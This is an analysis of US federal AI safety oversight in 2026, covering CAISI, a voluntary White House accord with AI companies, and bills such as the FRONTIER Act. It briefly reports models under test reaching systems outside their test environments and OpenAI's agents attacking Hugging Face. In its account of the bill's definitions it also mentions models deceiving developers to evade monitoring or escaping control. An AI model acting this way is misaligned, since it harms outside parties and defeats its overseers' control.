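The administration hired a director for CAISI in April 2026 and fired him within days. The next director resigned in July, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). By November the center still had no permanent head, and the director of NIST was filling in, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law, as Roll Call's *Federal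 AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported, but for now it exists at the Commerce Department's discretion.

CAISI also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report to it informally. Critics feared that officials would soften findings to suit the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more attention and money. Both could be true, but without published reports, outsiders can no longer compare what the center found with what the White House did, so the critics' fear is hard to test.

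CAISI still does technical work. In October it and Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran about 30 leading models on it. They got roughly half the questions right, and the best got about two-thirds. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question might be dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government chose chemistry, but a Scale executive told FedScoop that the company could build such tests in any field and give the government "a true governmentwide testing capacity". That would be close to what NTIA wanted, but the partnership took 20 months to produce its first test.

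NIST is also doing other work of general use. In July it announced a platform for grading models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It still offers its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, according to its web page *Super intelligence* (NIST, 2017), last revised in September 2026. The page's title comes from an order Trump signed that month telling agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The legal definition stayed the same (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

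### Self-policing and the reply to it

On September 29, 2026, the same day as the naming order, Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent external auditor to assess it, and put a committee of independent directors in charge. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding".

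Trump defends this approach by arguing that the companies know their systems and that regulation would slow them down and benefit China. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quoted his praise for the companies' "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, who advises him on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, signed the accord but called it only "a start".

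Critics replied that a company can withdraw from a voluntary review when it matters most. Senator Josh Hawley supported the June order but wanted its reviews to be mandatory, as did two advocacy groups quoted by Roll Call, the Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The events of 2026 give the critics some support. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed cases in which models under test reached systems outside the test environment, and the public depended on the companies to report them. The administration has not explained how it will check that the companies keep to the accord. But mandatory June reviews would not have addressed these cases, because they happened during testing and the reviews are tied to release. An incident database with a duty to report would have been more useful.

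Using outside auditors poses a similar problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argued that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on assessors they choose. "Entirely" is an overstatement, because the government also runs tests, but the accord does not change who picks the auditor.

Trump also told reporters that he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A few days later he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) listed its four leaders as the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's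 technology chief and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. The group cuts across sectors, and the FTC chairman has enforcement powers over most industries. But its announced job so far is to coordinate, and Trump did not make it responsible for any of the records or tests on NTIA's list.

### The seven tasks in December 2026

The table lists a task as partly done if a federal body does it for only some AI systems or without the powers to do it fully.

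| NTIA's task | What federal bodies do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of high-risk deployments | Agencies list their own uses, but private deployers are missing | In part |
| Database of adverse incidents | The 2026 clearinghouse handles software vulnerabilities, not harm from AI in general | Not done |
| Registry of audits | CAISI published some of its own tests, then stopped | Not done |
| Audit standards and auditor certification | NIST writes voluntary guidance on testing, but does not certify AI auditors | In part |
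| Review and certification before release | Agencies review some advanced models if developers agree, mainly for security risks | In part |
| Periodic claim substantiation | The Federal Trade Commission pursues false claims case by case | Not done |
| Coordination with other countries | The AI Safety Institute ran joint tests with Britain and started an international network | In part |

By this count, the executive branch has completed none of the seven tasks, done four in part and left three undone.

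## How the bills of 2026 compare with the recommendation

Congress would have to grant most of the powers that the executive branch lacks. In December 2024, senators introduced S. 5616, which would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill has a section on oversight of frontier AI models, certain computer chips and companies that rent out computing power. It died when that Congress ended a few weeks later. It was much narrower than NTIA's recommendation because it dealt with the most advanced models and the hardware behind them, not everyday uses such as hiring. Most of the 2026 bills are narrow in the same way.

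### The June proposals

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft is 269 pages long, partly because it includes several other bipartisan bills, on subjects from AI education to the energy use of data centers. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), one of those bills would write CAISI into law. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint a director to oversee evaluations of AI systems from the United States and its competitors.

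The draft would also have preempted state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The House Science Committee approved Obernolte's separate bill on CAISI, H.R. 9363, on June 25. The version before the committee that week (House Science Committee, 2026) gave the Secretary of Commerce 60 days to establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation". An earlier committee text listed security problems first among the director's duties, such as tampering, data leaks and "jailbreaks" (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The director would also set up a process for companies to sign voluntary testing agreements.

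The bill would give the center a firmer legal basis and make it harder for a future Commerce Secretary to abolish it or change its purpose. It would also authorize funding, as Roll Call reported, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money. But the testing agreements would remain voluntary, and expertise in jailbreaks would not much help an agency investigate a biased hiring tool.

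### How the FRONTIER Act would work

On July 23, three members from each party, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte's office described the bill as part of the Great American AI Act framework. Neither the bill nor its sponsors' summary mentions the NTIA report.

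The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. It sorts their developers into three tiers, and each tier has all the duties of the one below:

- Any company that has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. It must publish a report on each new model by the time it releases it, and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
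- A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past 36 months. It must publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does, and register with the government.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor that the government licenses.

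The safety frameworks and assessments cover only "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable, material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

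A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run most of this. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Under Secretary would have to issue rules on the minimum contents of a safety framework, rules for licensing and overseeing IVOs, and criteria for when a change to a model or framework is big enough to require new disclosures. The Under Secretary could also raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. That seems like a mistake, because developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computing power. A dangerous model could one day fall below the threshold, and only Congress could lower the threshold to cover it.

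A large developer would have to register before developing, releasing or operating a frontier model, by filing a statement of its identity, addresses, major owners and contacts. It would renew the statement every year and pay a fee. The Under Secretary would publish a list of the companies that had filed, and a company that failed to file would owe $10,000 a day.

**Incident reports.** A developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to think one had occurred. The June draft allowed 15 days, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include the theft of a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model. They also include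 a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk is materially higher.

These reports would cover some of the cases that worried members of Congress in 2026. In September, ten House members urged their leaders to act after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). An agent that breaks into another company's systems would probably count as a loss of control, although the bill does not define the phrase.

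Members of the public could report incidents too, but the Under Secretary would not have to review their reports. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) criticized the sponsors in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. An employee could presumably use the public channel to report an incident, but the bill would not protect them from being fired for it.

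To get a license as an IVO, an assessor would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests and methods. The developer would give its IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems. At least every six months, the IVO would report to the developer and the Under Secretary on whether the developer's precautions were adequate. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to judge whether that was enough. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, and would have to revoke the license of an IVO that, for example, departed from its plan in a way that seriously impaired its work.

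Precautions count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Competent assessors could easily disagree about this, because there is no agreed way to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic. The developer would also choose its own IVO, although from a government-approved pool. And the bill protects licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, so the threat of losing their license would probably be their main reason to be strict.

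The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argued that Congress should license private assessors instead of paying CAISI to run the tests. It said that adequate tests do not exist yet, and that licensing would draw money and talent into a field that now relies on a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research. That is a good reason to fund research on testing but a weaker one to leave the assessments to private firms, because the government would still need experts who could tell whether an applicant's methods worked.

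**Emergency orders.** The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting the Under Secretary, could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even one a company used only internally. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Violations could bring penalties of up to $10 million a day, and someone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

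No federal official outside the Commerce Department, not even the president, could restrict a frontier model to prevent an imminent catastrophe. The Food and Drug Administration could still act against a faulty medical device that contained the model.

### The office meant to run it

All of this depends on the Under Secretary. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the bill creates this job in a single line of its definitions, which gives the official a title and lets the Secretary of Commerce appoint them. The bill does not establish an office around the Under Secretary or authorize a budget. The registration fees could not fund the official's other work, because they may cover only the cost of registration.

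This is a serious problem for a bill with such short deadlines. An official with no staff would have six months to write the rules for safety frameworks and IVOs, and to set up a secure way to receive incident reports. The Secretary could lend people from CAISI, but CAISI is small and has trouble keeping a director. A Secretary who disliked the law could also appoint someone who did as little as possible.

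Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19 and promised the full text later, according to her press release on Targeted News Service. The updated version would create an Office of AI Security with a Senate-confirmed head. This answers much of the criticism, because an office established by law is harder to neglect than a lone official, and senators could question a nominee about how they would treat the companies. But confirmation can take months, which is a problem if the first rules are due in 180 days, and the president could still dismiss the head. The office would also need annual funding, and a budget the size of CAISI's would be small for an office that had to handle licensing, incident reports and checks on the work of IVOs.

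On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of a separate bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. It too would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers, and it would provide for civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Maloy, a Utah Republican, said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

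### The seven tasks and the FRONTIER Act

The table compares NTIA's list with the FRONTIER Act. Its last column considers only the new office in Trahan's revision.

| NTIA's task | FRONTIER Act as introduced | What Trahan's office would add |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of high-risk deployments | A public list of large frontier developers, but not of who uses their models | A permanent body to keep the list |
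| Database of adverse incidents | Confidential reports of critical safety incidents, with an anonymized yearly summary for Congress | Staff to read the reports |
| Registry of audits | Developers post redacted audits on their own websites and send copies to the government | A place to collect the copies |
| Audit standards and auditor certification | The Under Secretary sets minimum requirements for IVOs and licenses them; the yearly compliance auditors need no license | A Senate-confirmed official in charge |
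| Review and certification before release | No approval before release, but the Secretary can suspend a model in an emergency | Nothing by itself |
| Periodic claim substantiation | IVOs regularly assess how very large developers manage catastrophic risk, not whether products work as advertised | Nothing by itself |
| Coordination with other countries | None | Nothing by itself |

The bill goes further than NTIA's list on auditors, because it would let the government revoke an IVO's license and order a second assessment to check the first. It would also make incident reporting a legal duty and set a deadline for it, both of which NTIA had left open.

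But the bill would do this for very few companies and only for extreme harms. In the earlier example of the model that misreads foreign dates, neither the hospital's wrong date for a patient's last dose nor the false gaps in a job applicant's work history would count as a critical safety incident. Even if the developer had an IVO, the IVO would have no reason to look for the fault. The hospital, bank and employer would not register anything, so their regulators would still have no way to find out that all three used the same model.

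The FRONTIER Act partly covers the risks that belong to no sector by assigning authority over general-purpose models, but it leaves out their more ordinary failures. It does almost nothing about the lack of expertise at sectoral regulators. For example, it does not direct the Under Secretary to advise the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission or lend engineers to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It also limits access to incident reports to people with a specific need to know. That is sensible for reports about stolen model weights, but it could keep other agencies from learning about faults in their own fields.

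The sponsors may have good reasons for the narrow scope. Existing regulators are least equipped to handle catastrophic risks, and a small group of developers is much easier to oversee than every employer that screens résumés with AI. A narrow bill also has fewer opponents. A later Congress could expand the office to serve other agencies, which would be easier than starting a new one. Until then, a regulator that struggles with a lending model would have about as little help as it had in 2024.

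### Preemption and the federal office

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still regulate how hospitals or employers use AI, protect children and enforce general consumer law. State attorneys general could receive federal incident reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules.

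That is narrower than the June draft. According to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the change won over Public Knowledge, which had asked NTIA for a central AI regulator in 2023. ARI still objected to preemption.

The federal office would replace some of what states already do. The Future of Privacy Forum's analysis *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft largely shared state laws' definitions of frontier models and catastrophic risk. If Congress displaces those laws and then understaffs the federal office, the same companies could face less oversight than before.

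Timing is also a problem because the preemption section has no delayed start, so it would presumably apply as soon as the bill became law. Large developers, however, would have a year to publish their safety frameworks, and the largest would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the government had licensed one with room for clients. One supporter of the bill, quoted in a Trahan release archived by Capitol Releases, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready. Congress could do that by delaying preemption until the office's rules take effect.

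Senate negotiators were working on a broader trade in September. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), their draft would have given the federal government power to block unsafe models and placed a duty of care on AI companies, while overriding state AI laws. Jacobs, by contrast, called the SAFE AI proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and would let states adopt stronger protections. Under her approach, a weak federal office would do less damage because states could make up for it, but companies would have to follow more than one set of rules, which supporters of preemption want to avoid.

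### Prospects in the next Congress

None of these proposals is law. H.R. 9363 got through committee in June. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, and the SAFE AI Act was only an outline in November. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and take it through committee again.

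Control of Congress also changes in January, so different people will decide which bills get hearings and votes. Trahan, Jacobs and Beyer are Democrats and will probably have more say over the next version than they had under Republican leadership. That could mean a stronger office and less preemption. But Trump would have to sign the bill, unless two-thirds of both chambers overrode his veto. He has ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws and has kept his own model reviews voluntary, so in return for accepting mandatory rules, he may want more preemption than the FRONTIER Act offers.
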